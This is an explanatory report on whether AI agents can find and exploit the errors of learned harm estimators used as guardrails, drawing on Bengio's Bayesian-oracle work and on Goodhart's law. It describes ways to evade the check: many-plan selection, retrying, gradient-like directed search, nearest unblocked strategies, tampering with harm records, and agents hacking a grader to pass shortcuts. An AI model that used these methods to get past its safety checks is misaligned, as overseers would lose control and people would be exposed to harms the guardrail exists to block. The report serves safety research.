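# Can an AI agent exploit the learned harm estimator that guards it?

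## How a learned harm estimator guards an agent

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal and chooses its own actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Some safety proposals add a guardrail, a second component that estimates the probability that each proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Nobody can list the harm probability of every possible action in advance, so these designs estimate it with a neural network trained on data. The network will be wrong on some inputs, and an agent that benefits from getting its actions approved could benefit from those inputs. Researchers have not settled whether a capable agent would find them.

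### From proposal to action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest form of the arrangement. The agent proposes an action in some context, which is the current state of its surroundings and what has happened so far. The guardrail estimates the probability of harm from the context and the action. If the estimate exceeds a fixed rejection threshold, C, the guardrail blocks the action; otherwise the action runs. In the paper's simulations, the guardrail checks actions at every step, and an episode ends early if it rejects every available action.

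Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before the patch is installed, a predictor estimates how likely it is to repair the fault it targets, to interrupt an essential service, or to open a new security hole. The surrounding software compares these estimates with thresholds that people have set beforehand. The system can then approve the patch, reject it, request further checks, call in a human, or fall back on a safer option.

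The threshold applies to single actions, and small risks add up. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent taking 25 actions, each with a harm probability of 0.1, causes harm at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^25, or about 0.93. At 0.01 per action, the probability is 0.22. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an output with the log-odds if it withholds it, and blocks the output when the difference is too large. This rule assumes that withholding is the safe option, but an agent halfway through a task may need some other conservative default.

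### What the estimator is trying to compute

A guardrail would ideally use the true harm probability, P*, which is the probability of harm under the process that actually generates events. Outside a simulation, nobody knows P*. A reasoner can only have hypotheses about how the world works, each of which implies a harm probability for the proposed action, and evidence that favours some hypotheses over others.

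Bayes' rule turns these into one number. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability, its weight before any data. After n observations, its weight becomes its posterior probability, which is proportional to the prior times the probability the hypothesis gave those observations. The posterior predictive probability of harm is the average of the hypotheses' harm probabilities, weighted by their posteriors. P_n denotes the probabilities this procedure yields when computed exactly.

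Suppose there are two hypotheses about the patch. Under the first, the package has nothing to do with the payment service, and a patch interrupts payments with probability 0.001. Under the second, the two share code, and the probability is 0.5. With no evidence either way, each hypothesis gets a prior of 0.5. The agent's records then show that three earlier patches to the same package caused no trouble. That outcome has probability 0.125 if the code is shared and 0.997 if it isn't, so the posterior probability of shared code falls to 0.11. The posterior predictive probability of harm is 0.11 × 0.5 + 0.89 × 0.001, or about 0.057. This is above the threshold C of 0.01, so the guardrail blocks the patch. The probability of harm would fall below the threshold after six uneventful patches in total.

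An average over hypotheses can be low even when a minority of them imply a high probability of harm, so the 2024 paper also derives more cautious rules that use the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible.

### Why a neural network stands in for Bayes' rule

With two hypotheses the calculation fits on the back of an envelope. In general, the posterior probability of a hypothesis h given data D is

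P(h | D) = P(h) P(D | h) / Σ P(h′) P(D | h′),

and the sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis under consideration. The simulations of 2024 have ten yes-or-no features and hence at most 1,024 hypotheses, which a computer can simply enumerate. With a hundred such features there would be about 10^30. The 2026 design goes further still, since its hypotheses are causal models in the form of computer programs of unrestricted length. Exact inference is out of reach there, and Bengio and colleagues treat P_n as an ideal that a trained system can only approach.

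Older approximation methods, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, do a fresh and often long computation for each new question. Amortization moves the cost to the start. Developers train a network once, on a great many questions, and afterwards it answers any new one in a single quick pass. This report's subject depends on that network, the amortized estimator, whose output carries the symbol Q. (The 2026 design can also average over several explanations that it samples at run time. Q then means the final figure.)

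Neural posterior estimation, or NPE, is the plainest way to train one. A simulator draws parameters θ from the prior and then draws data D from the distribution that those parameters imply, which gives as many pairs (θ, D) as the developers can afford. The network, with weights φ, receives D and outputs a probability distribution q_φ(θ | D). Training adjusts the weights to minimise

L(φ) = E( −log q_φ(θ | D) ),

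the expected negative log probability that the network assigns to the true parameters, where the expectation runs over simulated pairs. This loss equals a constant plus the average, over simulated datasets, of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the exact posterior and the network's output. KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero only when they coincide. A network that reached the minimum would therefore reproduce the exact posterior on essentially all the data that the simulator produces. A similar argument covers a network that skips the parameters and outputs a harm probability directly: if it trains on simulated situations with the outcome attached, the same kind of loss is lowest at the posterior predictive probability.

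Generative flow networks offer another route, suited to hypotheses that have parts, such as a causal graph with arrows between variables. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe such a network as a stochastic policy that learns to sample objects in proportion to a reward. It starts from an empty graph and adds one arrow at a time, each with a learned probability, until it stops. The reward of the finished graph is its prior times its likelihood, which a computer can work out for one graph without summing over all the others. In a common version, training pushes every construction path towards the equation

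Z × (probability of building the graph along this path) = reward × (probability of retracing the path when dismantling the graph),

where Z is a constant that the network also learns. If the equation holds on every path, then adding up the paths that lead to one graph shows that the network produces it with probability reward / Z, which is exactly its posterior probability. A graph with three times the posterior weight of another turns up three times as often, whereas ordinary reward maximisation would keep returning the best graph alone. To estimate harm, the guardrail draws a batch of graphs and averages the harm probabilities they imply. Training only ever enforces the equation on the paths it has sampled, so a network can satisfy it well on those and badly elsewhere.

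### Two sources of error

The symbols P*, P_n and Q come from the 2026 paper, and they allow a simple split of the guardrail's total error on a given action:

P* − Q = (P* − P_n) + (P_n − Q).

The difference P* − P_n is the error an ideal Bayesian would still make, because there is too little data or because the prior and the hypotheses fit the world badly. The difference P_n − Q is the amortization error, which is how far the network's answer is from the exact Bayesian answer to the same question, given the same evidence.

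Suppose an action has P* = 0.30, P_n = 0.20 and Q = 0.004, and the threshold C is 0.01. The total error is 0.296, of which 0.10 comes from limited data or a wrong model and 0.196 from amortization. Because Q is below C, the guardrail approves the action despite its 30% chance of causing harm. Exact inference would also have underestimated the risk, but its estimate of 0.20 is twenty times the threshold, so the guardrail would have blocked the action. An action like this one, with a true harm probability above C and an estimate below it, is a missed harm. Missed harms can also occur without amortization error. If P_n had been 0.004, the guardrail would have approved the action even with a network that matched P_n exactly.

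More or better observations bring P_n closer to P*, while more training compute brings Q closer to P_n. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio (2024) is optimistic that a guardrail gets safer as computing power grows, because convergence to the posterior needs unlimited compute but not unlimited data.

That claim is about a limit, though, whereas a finite training run minimises average loss. On the action above, the network's answer of 0.004 instead of 0.20 adds about 0.61 nats of excess loss (nats are units of information based on natural logarithms). If such questions make up one in a million of the training set, they add only 0.0000006 to the average. Training would therefore do almost nothing to correct these errors, and a developer would not notice them in the loss curve. A safety margin, which the 2026 paper recommends, helps only if it is at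 least as large as the error. Here the operator would have to lower the threshold below 0.004, and the guardrail would then also reject every harmless action whose estimate lies between the new threshold and 0.01.

### How an agent's proposals reach the estimator

How much a rare error matters depends on how the agent's proposals come to the guardrail.

In the mildest arrangement, the agent makes one proposal and the guardrail passes or blocks it. The proposal comes from the agent's base policy, the distribution of actions it would propose before any selection against the guardrail. Suppose that out of 10,000 such proposals, the guardrail blocks 9,900 and passes 100, of which 99 are safe and 1 is harmful. If the agent does not try again after a block, one attempt in 10,000 leads to a harmful action that the guardrail missed.

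An agent usually tries again after a block, because somebody wants the task done. If it keeps proposing until something passes, the 9,900 blocked proposals are never executed, and one in every hundred executed actions is a missed harm. The estimator is no worse than before, but missed harms are 100 times as common among executed actions as among proposals, because only one proposal in 100 passes. The 2024 simulations are equivalent to this kind of retrying, since an agent that samples only from the allowed actions ends up with the same distribution as one that retries until it succeeds. (Their guardrails compute the posterior exactly, so they have no amortization error.) An agent can do more than retry blindly if it remembers which proposals failed and adjusts the next one.

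The third arrangement is training in which approval brings reward. The base policy no longer determines how likely each action is, because training changes what the agent proposes. A kind of action that made up one in 10,000 proposals at the start can become habitual if it passes the guardrail and earns more reward than the safe alternatives. This can happen even if no engineer writes an explicit reward for approval. If the agent trains with the guardrail in place and earns its reward by finishing tasks, a blocked action earns nothing, so training favours whatever gets through. Harmful actions may well earn more than safe ones. In the bandit problem from the 2024 simulations, for example, the device explodes when the payoff from an action exceeds a limit, a rule meant to mimic cases where profit and safety conflict.

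### The question as its authors left it

The 2024 paper ends with six open problems. The second is how to compute the posteriors, for which Bengio and colleagues suggest amortized inference with a neural network. This leads to the sixth problem, because neural networks lack robustness and are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone tunes an input until the network fails. Bengio and colleagues ask what would stop an agent from learning, over time, "to find loopholes in the risk estimator" that checks its proposals. Their guarantees do not address this problem because they concern exact posteriors. A co-author who shared Bengio's post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, expected readers to object that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part, and agreed with them.

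The main proponent of such guardrails today is LawZero, a non-profit research organisation that Bengio founded in 2025. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system that estimates probabilities and explains evidence but pursues no goals of its own. The 2025 paper lists guarding other AI agents as one of three uses for it. Bengio and colleagues planned to build a guardrail in the short term by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, and in the longer term to train an inference network from scratch to approximate the Bayesian posterior. Because an agent might get around the guardrail, they required it to be at least as cognitively capable as the agent, and proposed extra computation at run time as a further defence.

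By 2026 there was some evidence that agents try to learn how their work is checked. Lu and Bengio recount that during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated grader worked so that they could make answers reached by a shortcut look legitimate. The grader only checked whether an answer was correct, so the episode did not test a learned estimator, but it does show that these agents put great effort into studying a check they expected to face. Lu and Bengio want the Scientist AI guardrail to work alongside access controls, independent verification and monitoring.

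The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives the most detailed account of the design. Its central theorem bounds the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor. They limit the theorem's scope to misalignment that arises in the predictor itself, excluding adversarial queries and harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or compute. The action with Q = 0.004 is such a mistake, and an agent that has learned to propose actions like it is making adversarial queries.

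## The case that a capable agent will find the estimator's errors

The argument that an agent will learn to make such queries starts from Q's finite training run, which leaves some harmful actions with estimates below the threshold. The guardrail blocks all other harmful actions, so these are the only harmful ones the agent can take. Some of them would help it earn reward. An agent that keeps searching for actions that pass the guardrail and earn reward will eventually find some of these, and a more capable agent will find them sooner.

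The best-known version of the argument applies to measures in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, coined the term Goodhart's curse for what happens when a powerful system maximises a measure, U, that stands in for what people value, V. *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says such a system "seeks out upward divergence of U from V", so it ends up where U is high and V is not. For a guardrail, U is the estimated safety of an action and V is its actual safety. The essay compares AI alignment to rocket engineering, where "enormous pressures will break things that don't break in less extreme engineering domains".

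According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a related essay, if developers forbid a plan that a search process favoured, the search tends to settle on a very similar plan that is still allowed, because similar plans usually share whatever made the forbidden one attractive. For example, an agent that runs out of disk space might propose deleting the backups. If the guardrail blocks that, the agent might propose cutting the backup retention period to zero days, which would make the backup software delete them on schedule. The second proposal could pass if the estimator's training data contained many disasters from deleted backups and almost none from retention settings.

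Critics have rarely applied this argument specifically to Bayesian guardrails. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about the 2024 paper, objects that the bounds hold only if the true theory of the world is among the hypotheses and has a positive prior, and that checking this in an open-ended domain amounts to solving the original safety problem. The post doesn't discuss an agent that searches for errors. Bengio and colleagues still give the clearest statement of that worry, in their own list of open problems. Bengio also accepts the general premise. In *AI Scientists*, an earlier post, he cites work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) as showing that an AI trained this way would eventually resort to hacking, given enough computing power and intellect. The case against guardrails therefore has to draw on general results about selection.

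### Picking the lowest of many estimates

Selection can produce missed harms even when nobody is looking for them. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. That option probably ranks highest partly because the error in its estimate is favourable. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the paper's simplest example. Three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated.

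For a guardrail, it is easiest to work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Suppose the agent has 1,000 plans for a task, each with true log-odds of −2, or a harm probability of about 12%. The network's estimate for each plan is the true value plus an independent standard normal error. A threshold of 1% lies at log-odds of −4.6, so a plan passes only if its error is −2.6 or lower, which happens to about one plan in 200. The more plans the agent considers, the likelier it is to have one that passes:

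| Plans considered | Average lowest estimate (log-odds) | The same as a probability of harm | Chance that at least one plan passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | 12% | 0.5% |
| 10 | −3.5 | 2.8% | 5% |
| 100 | −4.5 | 1.1% | 38% |
| 1,000 | −5.2 | 0.5% | 99% |

With 1,000 plans, the agent almost certainly has one that the guardrail approves, and that plan still carries a 12% chance of harm.

The share of plans that pass depends heavily on the size of the errors. If their standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, nearly 10% of the plans pass. If it is 0.5, about one in ten million does. A search over a mixture of plans therefore tends to select the kinds of action whose harm the network estimates least accurately. The blogger TurnTrout gives the example of a raffle winner who can choose either a book, worth 10 and easy to appraise, or one of several widgets, worth 1 each and hard to appraise.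 The more widgets there are, the more likely the winner is to choose one. For an agent, the widgets might be unfamiliar commands and rarely used tools.

The example of the 1,000 plans is pessimistic in two ways. First, it treats the errors as independent, but a network that misjudges one way of installing a patch probably misjudges similar ways by a similar amount. If all 1,000 plans shared a single error, the chance that any of them passed would be 0.5%, the same as for one plan. Second, it makes all the plans equally dangerous. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. If one of the 1,000 plans had true log-odds of −8, it would nearly always get the lowest estimate, so an agent that picked the lowest estimate would nearly always pick a safe plan. But a guardrail only requires an estimate below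 the threshold, so the agent can choose whichever passing plan earns most. *Goodhart’s Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* makes the related point that the optimizer's curse persists for an agent that accepts any option above a set level.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and pull it towards the typical value for plans of that kind. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, therefore calls this the easiest version of the problem to beat: "just use Bayes!" Suppose the plans' true log-odds vary around −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The right correction then halves the distance between each estimate and −2, so a plan needs a raw estimate below −7.2 to pass. Only one in ten million plans with a true value of −2 would pass. But if the errors actually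 have a standard deviation of 2 and the operator believes it is 1, about one in 200 of those plans would pass.

An exact posterior already contains this correction. If the prior is right and the agent has no information that the guardrail lacks, choosing among values of P_n does not make outcomes systematically worse than estimated. But to correct for the amortization error, the operator would have to know how large it tends to be for that kind of action. *Goodhart's Curse* raises a similar objection to Bayesian caution in general. A cautious system avoids actions whose value is uncertain, but if it is confidently wrong about some actions, a wide search will select those.

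### Trying again, and learning from the answer

The same thing can happen one proposal at a time. Suppose 1% of an agent's proposals are harmful and the guardrail misses one in 1,000 of the harmful ones. Then one proposal in 100,000 is harmful and gets through. If the proposals are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 10,000 proposals is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 10%. After 100,000 proposals, which a thousand copies of an agent reach with a hundred each, it is 63%. To keep the chance below 1% over 100,000 proposals, the guardrail could miss only about one harmful proposal in 100,000, a hundredfold improvement. Real agents repeat themselves, and a repeated proposal doesn't give the guardrail another chance to fail, so these figures overstate the risk for an agent that makes few distinct proposals.

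All of this is chance selection, meaning that the agent's proposals don't depend on earlier verdicts. The number of proposals it needs to find a missed harm is roughly one divided by the share of its proposals that are missed harms. In a directed search, the agent uses each verdict to choose its next proposal and may need far fewer.

Suppose a harmful plan has an estimate of −2, and the agent can vary 20 details that don't affect the harm, such as the wording of comments or the order of some steps. Each detail has two settings, one of which lowers the estimate by 0.13. The plan passes only if all 20 details have that setting, which lowers the estimate by 2.6 to −4.6. An agent that picks settings at random needs about a million tries on average (2^20). An agent that sees the estimate can change one detail at a time, keep each change that lowers the estimate, and finish within 21 queries.

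A guardrail that returns only "approved" or "blocked" makes the estimator's errors harder to find, because a plan with 19 details right is blocked just like a plan with none right. The agent would do better to start from a harmless plan that passes and gradually add the harmful parts, using the verdicts to learn where the boundary lies.

In a comment on the conditions for Goodhart's curse, Sören Mind (2017) pointed out that if the measure is a neural network, manipulating its input to raise the measure is the standard problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs tuned to mislead a network. The usual methods for finding them follow the network's gradient and need access to its weights, but others need only its outputs. Researchers have measured adversarial attacks on neural posteriors.

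Training can quickly make a habit of a harmful action that the agent first proposed by chance and the estimator missed. If actions of this kind start as one proposal in 100,000 and their odds double in each round, they make up more than half of all proposals after 17 rounds. The agent doesn't need access to the estimate for this to happen, because the reward carries the information.

### The four forms of Goodhart's law

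The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control purposes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such collapses. In its basic model, a regulator cannot act on the true goal, so it chooses a cutoff on some measure and permits every state that scores at or above it. A guardrail fits this model closely, with the operator as the regulator and estimated safety as the measure.

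The 1,000 plans are an example of regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. It affects any agent that chooses among several proposals, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable as long as the measure is inexact.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the measure is no longer a good guide. The measure may be a simplification that fits only ordinary cases, or the world may work differently beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that under-report wind speed once it exceeds their design limits. An estimator that learned from patches by human engineers could fail this way on patches that no engineer would write. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats both the regressional and the extremal form as fairly minor concerns, on the grounds that they are mistakes of over-optimisation which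 developers should be able to avoid. A developer who controls how hard the agent optimises may well avoid them, but an operator who only runs the guardrail has less control over this.

Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure without improving the pupils' learning. An agent does much the same if it changes what the guardrail reads, for example by attaching a harmless description to a dangerous script. It could also tamper with the records of harm from which the guardrail learns. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the records show harm. As long as the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data cannot help identify the right one. Once the recording fails, the theory that predicts the records fits better, even though it is wrong about harm.

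Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goal, which can exploit any of the mechanisms above. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the agent knows the regulator's measure and ranks actions by its own benefit multiplied by the error in that measure. This ranking helps the agent among the actions the regulator approves, where positive errors are more common, but not over all actions if errors are as often negative as positive. In another case, the cobra effect, the regulator itself gives the agent a reason to raise the measure, as training that rewards approval does. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras supposedly led people to breed them.

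*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when language models optimise against a learned measure of quality. It says its experiments probably did not capture adversarial Goodhart, because the models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and it advises caution in extrapolating the results to stronger models. The break-in at Hugging Face that Lu and Bengio recount suggests that some agents have since become strong enough to use such strategies.

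The word "adversarial" can mislead, though. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the category is too broad to be very useful and is defined in terms of agents, whereas the regressional and extremal forms are statistical. In the cobra case, the agent need not intend to deceive, and it may not know the guardrail exists, because a missed harm earns reward just as a safe action does. *Goodhart's Curse* likewise describes a system that looks like an evil genie but is only "neutrally seeking out very large values of U".

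Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that generated strategies for a naval wargame, is an early example of search without intent. According to a comment under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, several times after the rules changed, it found a strategy close to its previous one. In such a case, an operator who inspects an agent's reasoning for signs of deception would find none.

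### Where the argument could fail

By definition, a harmful action passes a guardrail only if the guardrail misjudges it. This does not show that such actions are common, or that an agent would choose them.

It is fairly safe to assume that the estimator has errors, since even exact posteriors produced them in simulations by Bengio and colleagues in 2024. One of the cautious guardrails they tested considers only hypotheses that clear a plausibility cutoff, α, and uses the most pessimistic of them. A high cutoff leaves few hypotheses. In that case the guardrail still overestimated the probability of harm much of the time, but the overestimates came from the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, its estimates were usually too low. The agent in this test chose its actions at random, so the errors appeared without any search for them.

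The agent may be unable to cause a harm that the estimator misses. Some inputs that fool a network correspond to no working action, such as a garbled command that gets a low harm estimate but fails to run. A small set of actions also leaves little room for loopholes. *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of noughts and crosses, where someone who forbids the centre square can check every other square and be sure that none plays the same role. An operator could similarly check every command available to an agent with fifty fixed commands, at least in a narrow setting. Nobody can check every alternative available to an agent that writes and runs its own programs.

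The agent may also have no use for the missed harms within its reach. *Chaining the evil genie*, a forum essay that is sceptical of AI catastrophe, argues that designers don't have to make loopholes impossible, only "sufficiently hard that alternate paths become preferable". Suppose a safe solution earns 10 and a harmful shortcut earns 12, but the time and failed proposals needed to find the shortcut reduce its reward by 5. The agent then does better with the safe solution. This reasoning works if the agent bears the loss from searching. In training, the developer usually bears that loss, and an agent that has found a loophole can use it again without another search. The defence is better suited to an agent that encounters the guardrail only in deployment and has a limited budget.

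Even a wide search over a flawed measure need not end badly. *All I know is Goodhart* points out that the existence of a proxy doesn't by itself make maximising it pernicious, and that with symmetric uncertainty about the error, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, which describes how often very large errors occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended this to errors that are correlated with the goal. If the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more, then demanding a measure above a high level m yields an average goal of about

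m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point on the measure brings 0.8 points of the goal. In their heavy-tailed example, by contrast, the average goal falls towards its minimum as the demand on the measure rises.

For a guardrail, a stricter threshold does improve safety if the estimator's errors are normally distributed, but if they are heavy-tailed, the actions with the lowest harm estimates are mostly ones the network has badly misjudged. Which case describes a trained harm estimator is an empirical question. Majka and El-Mhamdi also leave adversaries out of their model, so even the favourable result doesn't cover an agent that seeks out the estimator's largest errors. *Goodhart's Curse* acknowledges that nobody has yet stated the exact conditions for the curse "in a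 convincing way".

Finally, missed harms may be too rare for the search available. If one proposal in a trillion is a missed harm, an agent that makes a billion independent proposals has a 0.1% chance of hitting one. For errors that rare, the argument depends on directed search, which works only if the estimate changes as proposals get closer to an error. In the example with 20 details, the estimate drops a little for each correct setting. If it stayed the same until all 20 were correct, an agent that could see the estimate would do no better than one that guessed.

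## The case that a cautious Bayesian guardrail can hold

The search argument works only if the guardrail underestimates the risk of some actions. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail that uses the harm probability from the most pessimistic hypothesis the evidence still leaves plausible, rather than an average over hypotheses. If the posterior is exact and two other conditions hold, this estimate is very unlikely ever to fall below the true harm probability, whichever actions the agent proposes and however long it searches.

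### The committee of theories

Bengio and colleagues introduce the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory about the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. Each member estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Averaging the estimates gives every member equal weight, which can go wrong if the correct member is in the minority. If nine members put the risk at 0.001 and the correct one puts it at 0.5, the average is about 0.05, a tenth of the true risk. Taking the highest estimate avoids this problem because it cannot be lower than the correct member's.

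In practice, some hypotheses are more plausible than others, and for almost any action, a broad prior will include a hypothesis that predicts disaster. The guardrail therefore has to drop the implausible hypotheses while keeping the true one.

### Independent observations

The paper's Proposition 3.3 covers the easier case, in which the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, like repeated rolls of the same die. It assumes that the hypotheses can be listed one by one, that all of them are different distributions, and that the true one, h*, has a positive prior probability. The posterior probability of h* then tends to 1 as data accumulate, and after some number of observations, N, it stays larger than that of any other hypothesis.

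The rule for this case multiplies each hypothesis's posterior by the harm probability it implies, selects the hypothesis s with the largest product, and uses the harm probability that s implies. After N observations,

P(h* | D) × harm(s) ≥ P(s | D) × harm(s) ≥ P(h* | D) × harm(h*).

The first inequality holds because h* has the largest posterior, and the second because s has the largest product. Dividing by P(h* | D) leaves harm(s) ≥ harm(h*), so the estimate is at least the true harm probability.

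The proposition does not give a value for N, and an operator who doesn't know h* cannot check whether the data have passed it. Reaching N can take many observations when a rival hypothesis makes predictions similar to those of h*. Each observation raises the log posterior odds of h* over the rival by, on average, the KL divergence between their predictions. If a kind of patch really fails 2% of the time and the rival predicts 1%, the log odds grow by about 0.0039 nats per patch. Starting from even odds, it takes about 1,200 patches to reach odds of 100 to 1.

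### Observations that depend on the agent

An agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The posterior probability of the true hypothesis therefore might not approach 1, but Proposition 4.2 shows that it is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior.

The proof tracks the quantity W = 1 / P(h* | D), which rises when the posterior probability of the true hypothesis h* falls. Suppose h* and a single rival each have a posterior of 0.5, so W is 2. The next log entry may contain a warning, which has probability 0.2 under h* and 0.6 under the rival. If the warning appears, the posterior of h* falls to 0.25 and W rises to 4. If it doesn't, the posterior rises to 0.67 and W falls to 1.5. Since h* generates the data, the warning appears with probability 0.2, so the expected value of the new W is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2, the same as before the entry.

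The same holds for any number of hypotheses. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies W by m(z) / p*(z), where p*(z) is the probability of z under h* and m(z) is its average probability over all hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors. The expected value of this factor under h* is the sum of p*(z) × m(z) / p*(z) over the possible outcomes. The p*(z) cancels, and the remaining m(z) add up to at most 1. So W never rises in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale.

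By Ville's inequality (1939), a non-negative supermartingale has a probability of at most 1/λ of ever reaching λ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a price ever multiplies by twenty is at most one in twenty, since otherwise an investor could buy now, sell at that point and make money on average. Setting λ = 1/δ gives Proposition 4.2, which states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of h* never falls below δ times its prior, P(h*). With a prior of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the floor is 0.005. The 5% chance of failure covers the whole run, however long it lasts.

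No better floor exists in general. Suppose h* has a prior of 0.1, and the first observation has probability 0.05 under h* but is certain under its only rival. If that observation occurs, the posterior of h* drops to about 0.0055. If the two hypotheses make the same predictions from then on, later data cannot raise it.

### Which hypotheses the guardrail keeps

Suppose three hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and imply harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.4 for a proposed action. The posterior predictive probability of harm is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 0.047.

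Proposition 4.3 bounds the probability of harm by the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by the floor, δ × P(h*). Here the largest product is 0.04 and the floor from above is 0.005, so the bound is 8, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Bengio and colleagues therefore prefer a second method, which uses the floor only to decide which hypotheses to consult.

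This method ranks the hypotheses by posterior, from highest to lowest. The guardrail keeps the hypothesis in position k if

P(h_k | D) ≥ α × [P(h_1 | D) + … + P(h_k | D)],

where α is the plausibility cutoff. In the example, the first hypothesis has a ratio of 0.6/0.6 = 1, the second 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 and the third 0.1/1.0 = 0.1. A cutoff of 0.2 keeps the first two, and a cutoff of 0.05 keeps all three. The guardrail then takes the highest harm probability among the hypotheses it has kept. With a rejection threshold C of 0.1, the rules decide as follows:

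| Rule | Hypotheses that count | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | All, as an average | 0.047 | Approve |
| Cautious maximum, α = 0.2 | First and second | 0.02 | Approve |
| Cautious maximum, α = 0.05 | All three | 0.4 | Block |
| Largest product (Proposition 3.3) | Third | 0.4 | Block |

With the higher cutoff, the cautious estimate is lower than the plain average because it excludes the third hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, the first two rules allow an action with a 40% chance of harm.

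The guardrail always keeps the top hypothesis. The set it keeps is finite because each further member multiplies the running total of posteriors by at least 1/(1 − α), and the total cannot exceed 1. For example, when the top posterior is 0.6 and α is 0.05, the guardrail keeps at most ten hypotheses, even if the prior covers infinitely many.

Any hypothesis with a posterior of at least α is in the set, since the sum in brackets never exceeds 1. If α is below the floor of δ × P(h*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the posterior of h* stays above α, so h* stays in the set throughout (Proposition 4.4). The maximum harm probability over the set is then at least the true harm probability at every step and in every context (Proposition 4.5).

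The true hypothesis stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/P(h*), so the guarantee depends on how the cutoff α compares with that hypothesis's prior, P(h*). If the three hypotheses start with equal priors of one third, this lower bound is 85% for a cutoff of 0.05 and only 40% for a cutoff of 0.2.

### Searching does not weaken the exact bound

Proposition 4.5 holds for all actions and contexts at once. The guarantee can fail only if h* drops out of the kept set, which depends on the observations so far, not on the action the agent proposes next. While h* is in the set, the estimate is high enough for every action. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, each plan had its own error, so the agent could choose the plan with the most favourable one. Against the exact bound, considering 1,000 plans gives an agent no better chance of a missed harm than considering one.

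The cautious rule also works against an agent that has information the guardrail lacks, whereas the posterior predictive does not. Suppose the agent has discovered that the third hypothesis is true. It can then look for actions that are dangerous only under that hypothesis. An action with a 95% chance of harm under the third hypothesis and almost none under the others has a posterior predictive of about 0.095, so a guardrail that averages would approve it at C = 0.1. With α = 0.05, the cautious maximum is 0.95, so the cautious guardrail blocks the action.

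Such an agent also cannot use its knowledge to push h* out of the set more often than δ allows. In the proof, no action raises the expected value of W, whatever the agent's reason for choosing it. This requires the hypotheses to predict what follows an action, not which action the agent will choose.

### What the bound needs

The bound requires the true hypothesis to have a positive prior probability, the condition that *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objected to. Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what can happen otherwise. To adapt their example to harm, suppose an operation fails half the time, but the prior is split evenly between only two hypotheses, a failure rate of 10% and one of 90%. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the 10% hypothesis by nine, and each failure divides them by nine. Successes and failures are equally likely, so the odds never settle. Whenever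 there have been two more successes than failures, the odds are 81 to 1, and a guardrail with α = 0.05 drops the 90% hypothesis. It then estimates the harm probability at 0.1 when the truth is 0.5, and an agent could wait for these moments to act.

When the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured by KL divergence. But KL divergence averages over all the data, so a hypothesis that predicts ordinary events very well can be among the closest even if it predicts rare harms badly.

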